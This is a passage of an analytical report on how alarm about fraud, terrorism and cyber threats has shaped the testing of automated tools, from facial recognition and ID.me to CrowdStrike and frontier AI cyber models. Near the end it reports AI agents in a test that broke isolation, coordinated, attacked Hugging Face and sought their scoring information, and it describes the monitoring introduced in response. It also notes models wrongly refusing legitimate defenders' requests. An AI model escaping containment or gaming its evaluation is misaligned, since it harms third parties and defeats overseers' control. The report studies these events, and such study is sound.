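Refusing a new tool is easier. DHS wanted to replace BioWatch's filters with machines that would analyse the air automatically, at a lifetime cost of about $5.8 billion. According to a 2012 GAO report, it planned to spend three years and $89 million, about 1.5 percent of that cost, on operational testing before deciding whether to deploy them. DHS cancelled the replacement in April 2014, after difficulties in earlier tests and an analysis suggesting that the benefits didn't justify the expense.

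Congress imposed a similar condition on new radiation detectors for ports. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* explains that the secretary of homeland security had to certify a "significant increase in operational effectiveness" before paying for a full rollout. Tests showed limited improvement over the old detectors, and DHS dropped the programme in 2011. Fear of nuclear terrorism was at least as strong as fear of a bomb at a checkpoint, so an alarming threat doesn't always override a testing standard.

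### Live facial recognition

Police in London and other parts of Britain now use live facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds. AI software measures the face of each person who passes a camera and compares it with a watchlist. If the similarity score is above a set threshold, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. Unlike SPOT, this gives police frequent feedback, because officers can check the identity of everyone they stop. They learn much less about the wanted people the software misses.

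London's Metropolitan Police ran trials of live facial recognition from 2016 to 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of them and reported in 2019 that officers had confirmed only 8 of 42 matches as correct. The force began using the technology routinely in early 2020. That August, the Court of Appeal ruled that another force, South Wales Police, had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex.

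The two forces then commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which published the results in 2023, three years after the Met began using the software routinely. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89 percent of the people it was supposed to find. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant racial difference in errors at that setting, but at lower thresholds the software wrongly flagged Black people more often. Police could therefore make the tool fairer by avoiding lower thresholds, and they could have learned this by testing it before they started using it.

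The Met has since reported better results from street deployments. In the year to September 2025 it counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces, although eight of the ten people were Black. Ten cases are too few to estimate bias precisely, and these figures also depend on where police put the cameras and whom they put on the watchlist.

Software for searching stored photographs has had more serious problems. Tests published in December 2025 found that, at one setting, the software police used with their national database produced false matches in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The Guardian reported that police chiefs raised the threshold for a match in 2024 to reduce this bias, which they knew about from testing, but returned to the less accurate setting a month later because forces complained of losing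 leads.

From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met tried fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. The Met plans to put such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the Met to wait until Parliament legislates, and cites a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match.

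The government also credits the cameras with helping to reduce crime. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 percent from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21 percent. These figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the cameras. The Met would need to compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras to find that out.

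Ministers announced the new rules in November 2026, after a consultation that began in December 2025. An independent watchdog will oversee police use of the technology and can seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. Police technology will have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and officers will be able to use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the framework will also apply to some other public bodies.

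The European Union has been stricter. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a specific terrorist attack.

A test for bias doesn't show whether a tool reduces crime. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Britain's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the government's plans but asked who would judge whether each use of the technology was effective and acceptable. When he wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament but had already spent £11 million on tripling the number of facial recognition vans.

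The government has publicly justified those vans mainly as a way to catch offenders, with little arms-race framing. Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, also wants more technology while his budget is tight. Police can therefore deploy a tool before independent testers have examined it even when nobody is warning of a rival or responding to a recent attack.

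## How did alarm about fraud affect the testing of fraud detection?

A fraud detector is easier to test than a tool for finding terrorists because fraud is common enough for an agency to measure how well the detector works. The results can still be misleading if the test uses the wrong mix of claims.

Suppose an agency receives a million benefit claims, of which 1 percent are fraudulent. It buys a tool that correctly classifies 95 percent of fraudulent claims and 95 percent of genuine ones. The tool flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine ones, so only about 16 percent of its flags are correct. If the vendor had tested the same tool on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine claims, 95 percent of the flags would have been correct.

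The agency could set the tool to flag fewer claims. If it wrongly flagged only one genuine claim in a thousand and still caught 60 percent of the fraud, about 86 percent of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 4,000 fraudulent claims. The better setting depends partly on what happens to the people it flags, because a stopped payment can make someone lose their home, while a phone call to confirm an address is only a nuisance.

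Exaggerated losses can make testing look too expensive, as in the earlier deploy-or-test calculation. An exaggerated fraud rate can also make an untested tool look accurate. An agency that believes half of all claims are fraudulent will expect 95 percent of this tool's flags to be right, and may see little reason to test the tool.

### ID.me and the $400 billion

ID.me sells online identity checks to American government agencies. An applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and face-matching software compares the two pictures. During the pandemic, states hired the company to stop criminals from claiming unemployment benefits in other people's names.

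The fraud was real. CNN (2021) reported that Maryland uncovered a criminal enterprise in 2020 and stopped $500 million in fraudulent claims. The Labor Department's inspector general found that four states had paid $9.9 billion on 1.1 million probably fraudulent claims between late March and September 2020.

In June 2021, ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, told Axios that the country had lost more than $400 billion to fraudulent claims and that as much as half of all unemployment money might have been stolen. The same day, the senior Republican on the committee that oversees unemployment insurance used the figure to demand a new anti-fraud law, calling the loss the greatest theft of tax dollars in American history (House Ways and Means Committee, *Brady*, 2021).

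The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022) reports that House investigators repeatedly asked ID.me how it had reached its $400 billion figure and were given no method. Several of the estimates ID.me offered in support were much lower and came out after Hall had spoken. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had estimated $357 billion, but it used ID.me's figure to do so. The investigators compared the $400 billion with the $45.7 billion in potential fraud that the Labor Department's inspector general had identified.

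According to Insurance Journal, ID.me replied that it was too early to call its estimate baseless or too high because government audits were unfinished. ID.me was right that the official figure of $45.7 billion would rise. That figure covered only claims with certain warning signs, such as a dead person's Social Security number. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* later put the fraud at more than $60 billion, with a warning about the method's limits. A fuller study, GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), estimated $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all benefits paid. The Labor Department thought this estimate was probably too high.

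Hall's figure was therefore about three to four times GAO's estimate, though the investigators' comparison might suggest it was nearly ten times the true amount. The difference still matters for the 95-percent-accurate tool. If half of claims were fraudulent, 5 percent of the people it flagged would be innocent. At a fraud rate of 13 percent, the middle of GAO's range, about 26 percent would be. This comparison is rough because GAO measured the share of money lost, not the share of claims.

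The company's fraud director was still defending the $400 billion figure in 2024. Taylor (2024), in *Reforming Unemployment Insurance to Support American Workers and Businesses*, told Congress that the figure drew on data and observations from 27 states and that state audits could miss identity theft. Taylor also pointed out that many states had failed to report fraud properly early in the pandemic. These points suggest official totals may be too low, but they don't explain how the $400 billion figure was calculated.

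### Most states had already signed

The investigators counted at least 25 state agencies that had hired ID.me, for nearly $45 million in total. They described Hall's claim as an apparent attempt to increase demand for the company's services. Bloomberg Law's headline, *ID.me Overstated Jobless Fraud to Win Contracts, House Finds* (2022), presented that motive as a finding. Hall denied that, and wrote that 43 agencies had chosen ID.me before he made the claim, according to PYMNTS's *Congressional Committees Say ID.me Provided Inaccurate Info About Fraud*.

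A contract list that ID.me gave Congress broadly supports him, although its numbers differ. The list includes 44 government partners, 35 of which had contracts dated before 10 June 2021, when Axios published the claim. Of the 27 state agencies on the list that handle unemployment or workforce services, 25 had signed by then.

| Contract date | State unemployment and workforce agencies |
|---|---|
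| Before 27 December 2020 | 11 |
| 27 December 2020 to 31 January 2021 | 6 |
| 1 February to 9 June 2021 | 8 |
| 10 June 2021 or later | 2 |

Georgia, one of the last two, had been trying the service since August 2020. The June 2021 statement can't have caused contracts that states had already signed, so it explains almost none of the initial adoption. It may still have helped ID.me keep or enlarge contracts, or win federal ones, but we can't tell from the dates.

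However, the House Oversight Committee (2022) noted that Hall had already put the fraud at $100 billion in February 2021. Within two months, ID.me had raised $100 million from investors and gone from 15 partner states to 22. This earlier estimate could have influenced the eight agencies that signed between February and June. It was also much less obviously inflated, since it matches the bottom of GAO's later range, though GAO counted fraud up to May 2023.

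A new law better explains many of these contracts. On 27 December 2020 Congress gave states 30 days to have procedures in place for checking the identity of people claiming a new type of pandemic benefit. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 28-20, Change 1* (2021) offered states another $100 million to fight fraud, which they could spend on identity checks. Six agencies signed with ID.me in the next five weeks, four of them on 31 January. But the law didn't require face matching, and the department offered states a free identity check that used data from the credit bureau Experian.

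### Testing on the people who were easiest to test

ID.me had some evidence from early use. In July 2020 Florida invited about 52,000 claimants flagged by its own fraud filters to verify their identities through the company. Only about 26 percent tried, and 86 percent of those succeeded, or roughly 11,600 people. In Georgia, more than 14,000 of about 78,000 flagged claimants succeeded. ID.me (2022) presented these pilots as proof that the service worked, and it did clear thousands of people whom the states' older filters had flagged.

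The pilots left out the claimants who mattered most for a wider rollout, those nobody had flagged. Fraud is presumably much rarer among them, so false positives matter more. The pilots also couldn't show why most people never tried. Many were probably criminals, but others may have missed the message or had no smartphone. Genuine claimants who gave up would have looked the same as thieves unless someone followed up a sample in another way.

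The same problem affects the company's claims about savings. ID.me told PYMNTS in 2022 that five states had credited it with helping to prevent $238 billion in fraud, and Taylor later raised the total to $273 billion. Both figures are far larger than GAO's estimate of the fraud that succeeded. They could still be right, because criminals may have filed many more claims than states paid. But a state that counts every abandoned claim as prevented fraud will also count genuine claimants who gave up.

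Between 10 and 15 percent of users couldn't pass the automated check and had to show their documents to an employee by video. In April 2021, the average wait for a video call was more than four hours in 14 of the 21 states where ID.me was checking unemployment claimants. It was nearly ten hours in North Dakota but six minutes in New Jersey, which also let people verify their identity in person through another company. That month, ID.me told the tax authorities that the wait was about two hours.

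ID.me said the long waits were temporary and blamed them on historic levels of fraud. Fraud may explain much of the demand, but an operational test with realistic numbers of claimants could have warned states that the company needed more staff. People who had just lost their jobs had to wait for rent money while ID.me hired more staff.

Nobody seems to have tested the face matching much either. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *ETA and States Need to Ensure the Use of Identity Verification Service* (2023) reports that 24 state agencies were using contractors with this technology, and 22 of them said it had reduced improper payments. But the Labor Department did not know of any specific efforts by states to test it for bias. In laboratory tests by NIST, software failed to match photographs of the same person from less than 0.5 percent to more than 10 percent of the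 time, depending on the algorithm. NIST later found that bad photographs caused many of the differences between demographic groups, for example when a camera underexposed dark skin. A laboratory score therefore doesn't show how well the software will handle selfies taken on cheap phones in poor light.

ID.me bought its face-matching software from other companies, including Amazon, and had no general data on the software's error rates. In the year before June 2022, it ran two analyses of whether people with darker skin failed the automated check more often. ID.me (2022) told Congress that neither found a statistically significant relationship. Those results are reassuring, but most of the states had signed their contracts before the company ran the analyses.

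Oregon did more than most states. After press reports about face matching, it paused the automatic process and compared how many people in different groups completed the check. It found differences but couldn't establish their cause, so it contacted claimants and used what it learned to design remedies. It also shared the study with other states.

Some agencies may not have known what to test. Matching a selfie with one identity document produces different errors from searching for the same face among millions of other users. In 18 of the 24 states, the contracts did not clearly identify which method the contractor would use. ID.me said in January 2022 that it didn't search for faces among many others, then admitted within days that it did, to catch people using several identities. The company says this search flags about 8 users in 10,000 and that a person reviews every case.

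States skipped testing for bias while they were losing a great deal of money, but nobody had required the test, so skipping it does not mean that they lowered a testing standard. ID.me held an independent certification under NIST's rules for identity checks. In 2023, the inspector general was still recommending that the Labor Department require states to test for bias, and the department agreed and promised guidance by that September.

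The fraud cost an average of about $3 billion a month over the 38 months that GAO studied. With losses that large, a state could reasonably refuse to test an identity check for three months before using it. But it could have started with a few thousand ordinary claimants, chosen at random, and had staff contact everyone who failed or gave up. Within a few weeks, it would have known how many of them were genuine. The alarm justified a quick start, and the losses were large enough to prompt one without being exaggerated. But neither the alarm nor the exaggeration explains why states didn't do this follow-up once the system was running.

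Under ID.me's contracts, agencies paid only when a user succeeded, which gave the company one incentive to avoid wrongly rejecting people. In an earlier case, Michigan had the opposite incentive because it could collect money from the people it accused.

### Michigan's automatic accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of fraud. The software compared claimants' records with their employers' and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records didn't match. The questionnaire went to an online account that people had little reason to check after their benefits ended. Anyone who didn't reply within ten days could receive a letter accusing them of fraud. The state demanded the benefits back with interest and a fine of 400 percent, and 30 days after the letter it began taking money from people's wages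 and tax refunds.

Drawing largely on lawsuits, Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes two of the rules. If a claimant and an employer disagreed about why a job had ended, MiDAS treated the employer's account as true and the claimant's as a lie. It also spread people's earnings over weeks when they weren't working. One man earned $9,407 in early 2015 before his employer laid him off in February. The agency divided this by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned about $724 a week while claiming benefits.

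MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. The agency later reviewed 22,000 of the accusations MiDAS had made and found that 93 percent were wrong. In another group of cases, where staff had been involved, 44 percent were wrong. People lost homes and jobs, and more than a thousand filed for bankruptcy.

The 93 percent error rate is the share of reviewed accusations that were wrong, not the share of all claimants that MiDAS misjudged. When fraud is rare enough, even a tool that judges most claims correctly can make accusations that are wrong this often, which is why the state needed people to investigate before it fined anyone. The rules MiDAS used were also faulty, and the agency could have found that out by running them on cases that investigators had already settled.

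Officials' desire to save money and collect more of it explains MiDAS much better than arms-race framing does. In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's auditor had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. A 2011 law cut the maximum period of benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and funded fraud-detection software. The agency also laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud. Nothing in these accounts suggests that officials thought criminals were outpacing the state's defenses.

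The agency stopped using the system without human review in late 2015. Michigan later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over the seizures, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. It covered only about 3,000 people, partly because Michigan's supreme court had excluded anyone whose money the state first took before March 2015.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Alarm about fraud did more to shape the Dutch case. In 2013 Dutch television reported that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register at an address, claim benefits and go home. The gangs had taken only a few million euros, but the story embarrassed the government, and politicians of most parties demanded tougher action.

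The tax authority, which paid childcare benefits, set up a team to look for organised fraud. It also used a computer model that gave applications a risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how developers trained the model on correct and incorrect past applications. The model therefore learned to find mistakes, which are much more common than fraud. Not being a Dutch citizen raised an applicant's score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications without any information about why the scores were high.

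Under the authority's strict reading of the law, parents who couldn't prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters and refused them affordable repayment plans. The government initially estimated that about 26,000 parents had suffered.

A parliamentary committee published its findings in *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. The report concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

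The inquiry gives some support to the idea that alarm weakens safeguards, because politicians and officials became much tougher on fraud after the television reports. But the strict repayment rules came from a law that was already in force, and the government also expected its extra checks to recover more than they cost. Testing the risk model properly might have protected some families from suspicion, but it wouldn't have stopped the authority from demanding a year's benefit back over a small mistake. The politicians were also reacting to a past scandal, not racing a rival with better technology.

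### Deepfakes and a new arms race

Explicit arms-race framing has become more common since criminals began using AI to imitate people. In April 2025 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave a speech called *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*. He said that criminals can cheaply try many methods and need only a few to succeed, while companies build their defences more slowly because they go through rigorous review and testing. This is close to the argument that testing helps the attacker, although Barr wanted banks to improve their defences and didn't ask them to stop testing.

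The danger is real. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which everyone else, including a senior executive, was a deepfake. Banks that recognise customers by their voices are also vulnerable, because software can copy a voice from a short recording.

Claims about the scale of the problem often come from people who sell protection against it. Signicat, a European identity company, reported in early 2025 that deepfake fraud attempts had risen by more than 2,000 percent in three years. Such attempts were very rare at the start of that period, so even a modest number later would be a huge percentage rise. A company also finds more deepfakes when it gains customers or improves its detector, and a failed attempt costs its target little. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative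 AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, an increase of about a third each year.

Loss figures from other organisations are less dramatic and show different trends. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, a quarter more than the year before, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The number of reports hardly changed, but a larger share of them involved a loss. In Britain, the banks' trade association, UK Finance, counted £1.17 billion in losses in 2024, about the same as in 2023. It reported a 3 percent rise in the first half of 2025. British criminals could use the same AI tools as American ones, so the tools alone are unlikely to explain the American increase.

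None of these totals separates fraud that used AI from fraud that didn't. The biggest American losses were to investment scams, in which criminals may or may not use AI to write their messages. The totals are also too low, because many victims never report their losses. They are good evidence that fraud is a large problem, and a growing one in the United States, but they can't show whether deepfakes are defeating banks' defences faster than banks can improve them.

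The framing has helped ID.me, or at least has not hurt it. In September 2025 the company raised more money, which FinTech Global's *Digital ID firm ID.me secures $340m to fight AI fraud* (2025) presented as a response to AI fraud. A few months later, Biometric Update's *US Treasury awards ID.me $1B five-year contract* (2026) reported the Treasury award. Neither event shows that an agency cut a test, and both would make sense if ID.me's service works well.

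A company in this market may also argue for stricter testing when this hurts a competitor. In 2024 Taylor complained that federal agencies were encouraging states to adopt Login.gov, the government's national identity service and an alternative to ID.me, before it had shown that it met the government's own standards. The complaint had some basis, since a watchdog had found in 2023 that the officials running Login.gov misled other agencies about whether it met NIST's standard.

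### A statistic the wrong way round

Alarm about fraud recently led the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions, to introduce a new fraud check. In March 2025 a member of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, said on television that 40 percent of calls to the agency about changing bank details came from fraudsters. The agency's actual figure was that about 40 percent of fraud involving bank details began with a phone call.

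The share of frauds that begin by phone can be very different from the share of phone calls that are fraudulent. Suppose an agency gets 10,000 calls a week and discovers 100 frauds, 40 of which began by phone. Those 40 calls account for 40 percent of the frauds but only 0.4 percent of the calls.

In April the agency began running anti-fraud checks on benefit claims made by phone. The news site Nextgov/FCW reported in May, from an internal document, that the checks had found two claims out of more than 110,000 with a high probability of fraud and had slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25 percent. The result doesn't show how many callers were trying to steal pensions by changing bank details, which is a different kind of fraud. But a short trial on a few thousand claims would have shown the agency that the checks would delay many people and find almost no fraudulent claims.

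### What a new fraud tool has to pass

The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum gave federal agencies until April 2026 to start following its testing rules for high-impact AI. The memorandum doesn't govern state agencies, which run unemployment insurance and bought most of the face-matching systems during the pandemic. The European Union's AI Act also leaves a gap by excluding tools for detecting financial fraud from one of its high-risk categories.

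NIST revised its rules for identity checks in August 2025. Under the new version, companies are to assess how well face matching works for different demographic groups under realistic conditions, and to protect against criminals who feed fake video into the check instead of using a camera. Federal agencies have to follow these rules, and states can write them into contracts.

Researchers can test these products independently. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) compared commercial identity checks across demographic groups and found that some treated the groups equally and others did not. Researchers from the federal agency that runs Login.gov took part in the study. States could have used a comparison like this when they chose a supplier in 2020.

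Some states have made their own rules. The Labor Department's inspector general noted in 2023 that Colorado requires agencies to publish a detailed accountability report before they buy or build a facial recognition service, and to update it at least every two years. Elsewhere, an agency that buys a deepfake detector can accept the vendor's accuracy figure without finding out how many of the people the detector flags are genuine, unless state law or federal funding conditions require more.

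## Has competition weakened testing of AI models and cyber defences?

Companies that make cyber defences mostly decide for themselves how much to test their products. They also have to update them constantly, because attackers keep changing their methods. On 19 July 2024, such an update caused one of the largest computer outages in history.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. Falcon's sensor runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can see almost everything the computer does and start before most malicious programs, but a serious fault in the kernel crashes the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that a faulty Falcon update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

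### A fast route for new threats

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. New versions of the sensor, including its AI models, went through the slower process. Engineers ran automated and manual tests, and CrowdStrike then installed the new version on its own computers before releasing it to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

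CrowdStrike used the fast route for "Rapid Response Content", small files of rules that specify which behaviour the sensor should look for. It sent these files over the internet so that it could respond to new threats without changing the sensor's code. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, but CrowdStrike did not release the files in stages, and customers had much less control over when they arrived.

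In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could look for attacks on named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The new rules had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed the mismatch for almost five months because all 12 automated test cases, and the first four sets of rules sent to customers, had a "wildcard" in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.

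On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. The Content Validator passed it because the validator was also written as if the sensor would supply 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed had to be repaired by hand. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the company's Windows sensors were online again.

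CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and added tests with something specific in every field. It also started testing each new set of rules instead of relying on one test of each type. New rules now go through a staged rollout, and customers can choose when and where to install them.

CrowdStrike could probably have delayed the July update by a few hours with little harm to customers, because the update only gathered information about possible new attack techniques. Rules that block new attacks are more urgent, since they are useless if they arrive after the attack. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to one in a thousand of the computers that crashed, about 8,500 would have failed, and engineers could have stopped the release. A test with a specific value in the 21st field would have found the fault even sooner,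 but nobody at CrowdStrike thought of it, and a slower schedule might not have changed that.

Nothing in CrowdStrike's two reports suggests that a competitor, or talk of an arms race, led the company to skip a test. CrowdStrike said it trusted the July rules because that type of rule had passed a stress test in March, the validator had approved the files, and earlier rules had worked. The belief that attackers move quickly helps explain why the company had a fast route for releasing rules. But the rules that failed used ordinary pattern matching, and CrowdStrike's AI models went through the slower, more careful process.

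### Giving defenders a head start

CrowdStrike was among the first companies to receive Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. According to Nolan (2026), the company worried that the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

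The argument for giving defenders early access to models that find flaws is that they can fix those flaws before attackers find and exploit them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

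That forecast is about both attackers and Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic sells the model. The flaws themselves are better evidence that defenders had work to do. But Anthropic also wrote that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing flaws. A volunteer who maintains free software and already has 500 unfixed flaws gains little from a month's early notice of another 500. A head start therefore helps organisations most when they have enough staff to fix what they find.

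Anthropic's warning that attackers would soon catch up supported something like a staged rollout of the model rather than a general release. In June 2026 it gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. It said general release would need much stronger safeguards against misuse, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built.

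OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and that OpenAI later added more levels of access for users who could show they were defenders. The programme addresses mistaken refusals of legitimate requests. A request to break into a company's network looks much the same whether it comes from the company's own security team or from a thief, so a cautious model refuses both. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had run into such refusals.

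Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. OpenAI doesn't approve everyone, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to its specialised models. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives most defenders a general model with fewer filters on security work. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for riskier tasks, such as writing code that exploits a flaw. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, complied with 95 percent, while the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with 1.5 percent, or 2 percent with Blue access.

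OpenAI's test measured whether the model would answer, not how good its answers were. A model that almost never refuses is safe only if OpenAI has chosen its users well. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published by OpenAI, reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September 2026. The company also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, and hoped defenders would use the subsidised access within six months. The money could protect water utilities that can't afford security experts, and it could also win OpenAI customers who might otherwise have gone to Anthropic.

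### What the companies test before giving access

Before launching GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model's hacking abilities were and rated them "High", but below "Critical". A model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI promised to publish fuller test results later in a report called a system card. Anthropic already had one for Mythos Preview, which covered the model's abilities and safety tests.

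Some of OpenAI's protections also came after the launch on 10 August. Until 1 September, OpenAI didn't require individual users to have a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in, and it was still working on better monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from misbehaviour by the model. It released GPT-5.6-Cyber anyway because it believed defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare".

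OpenAI used the expected progress of attackers to justify accepting a risk before all its protections were ready, which is close to the argument that the vendor made to the benefits agency. It still ran the capability tests its own rules required. Defenders may really have little time before attackers catch up. OpenAI's researchers used the new model to find two previously unknown flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined, and reported them to Google. They also found more than 400 flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater control.

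Capability tests show what a model could do for an attacker, but a water utility also needs to know whether the model might damage its pumps by mistake. Only operational testing on the utility's own equipment, or on a good copy, can show this. OpenAI advises customers to keep the model away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to review its actions. The company changed its coding tool's default settings to encourage these reviews but did not make them compulsory for everyone.

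### When the test itself is dangerous

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that hundreds had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI would score them.

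Engineers can test an email filter safely on old messages. But they can only find out how well an agent breaks into networks by letting it try, and they must make sure it can't reach anyone else's network.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by immediately stopping research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI then restarted these runs individually under stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

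Before the break-in, OpenAI monitored only some of the runs in which models used tools, mainly those it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring of all such training and testing for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated monitors check for behaviour such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards, and OpenAI aims to have staff alerted within 30 minutes. If a serious alarm goes off and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

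The benefits agency's calculation counted only the attacks that would succeed while the agency tested its tool. Testing a cyber agent also requires expensive safeguards and can itself cause harm. A company might therefore decide to test less, but without the test, the agents would have behaved the same way on a customer's network, where fewer people would have been looking for that behaviour.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that a badly behaved model could do harm during training or internal tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training.

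### OpenAI's competitor clause

Developers of frontier models write many of their own safety rules, and two of the leading companies have included their competitors in them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, or in improving AI itself must have strong enough safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability needs them during development as well. But a rival might develop or release such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements if it meets four conditions:

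- It rigorously confirms what the rival has done.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning behind this clause is partly sound. If criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still hinder honest users. The last condition is meant to prevent what OpenAI calls a "race to the bottom", but it doesn't entirely do so because the minimum still depends on the least careful company. If one developer cuts its protection by half, OpenAI could go almost as low, and other companies with similar clauses could follow. Each change might add little risk, but the combined effect could be large.

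OpenAI's clause applies to safeguards such as filters and monitoring, and the company would still have to test what its models can do. The clause could lower the testing standard indirectly, because a company that accepts weaker safeguards also needs less evidence that they work.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out, and also reported that the same revision made testing for the ability to spread disinformation voluntary. In the framework, OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It also thought that many of the problems needed solutions from society. OpenAI did not mention rivals in explaining this, so a developer can drop a test for reasons other than competition.

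*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions OpenAI's framework demands, requests, encourages or merely allows. It concludes that the framework doesn't require OpenAI to evaluate any risk. OpenAI's chief executive can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group or decide without them, and at the time he also helped lead the board committee that oversees such decisions. The paper finds that he could deploy more dangerous models, especially if other developers did.

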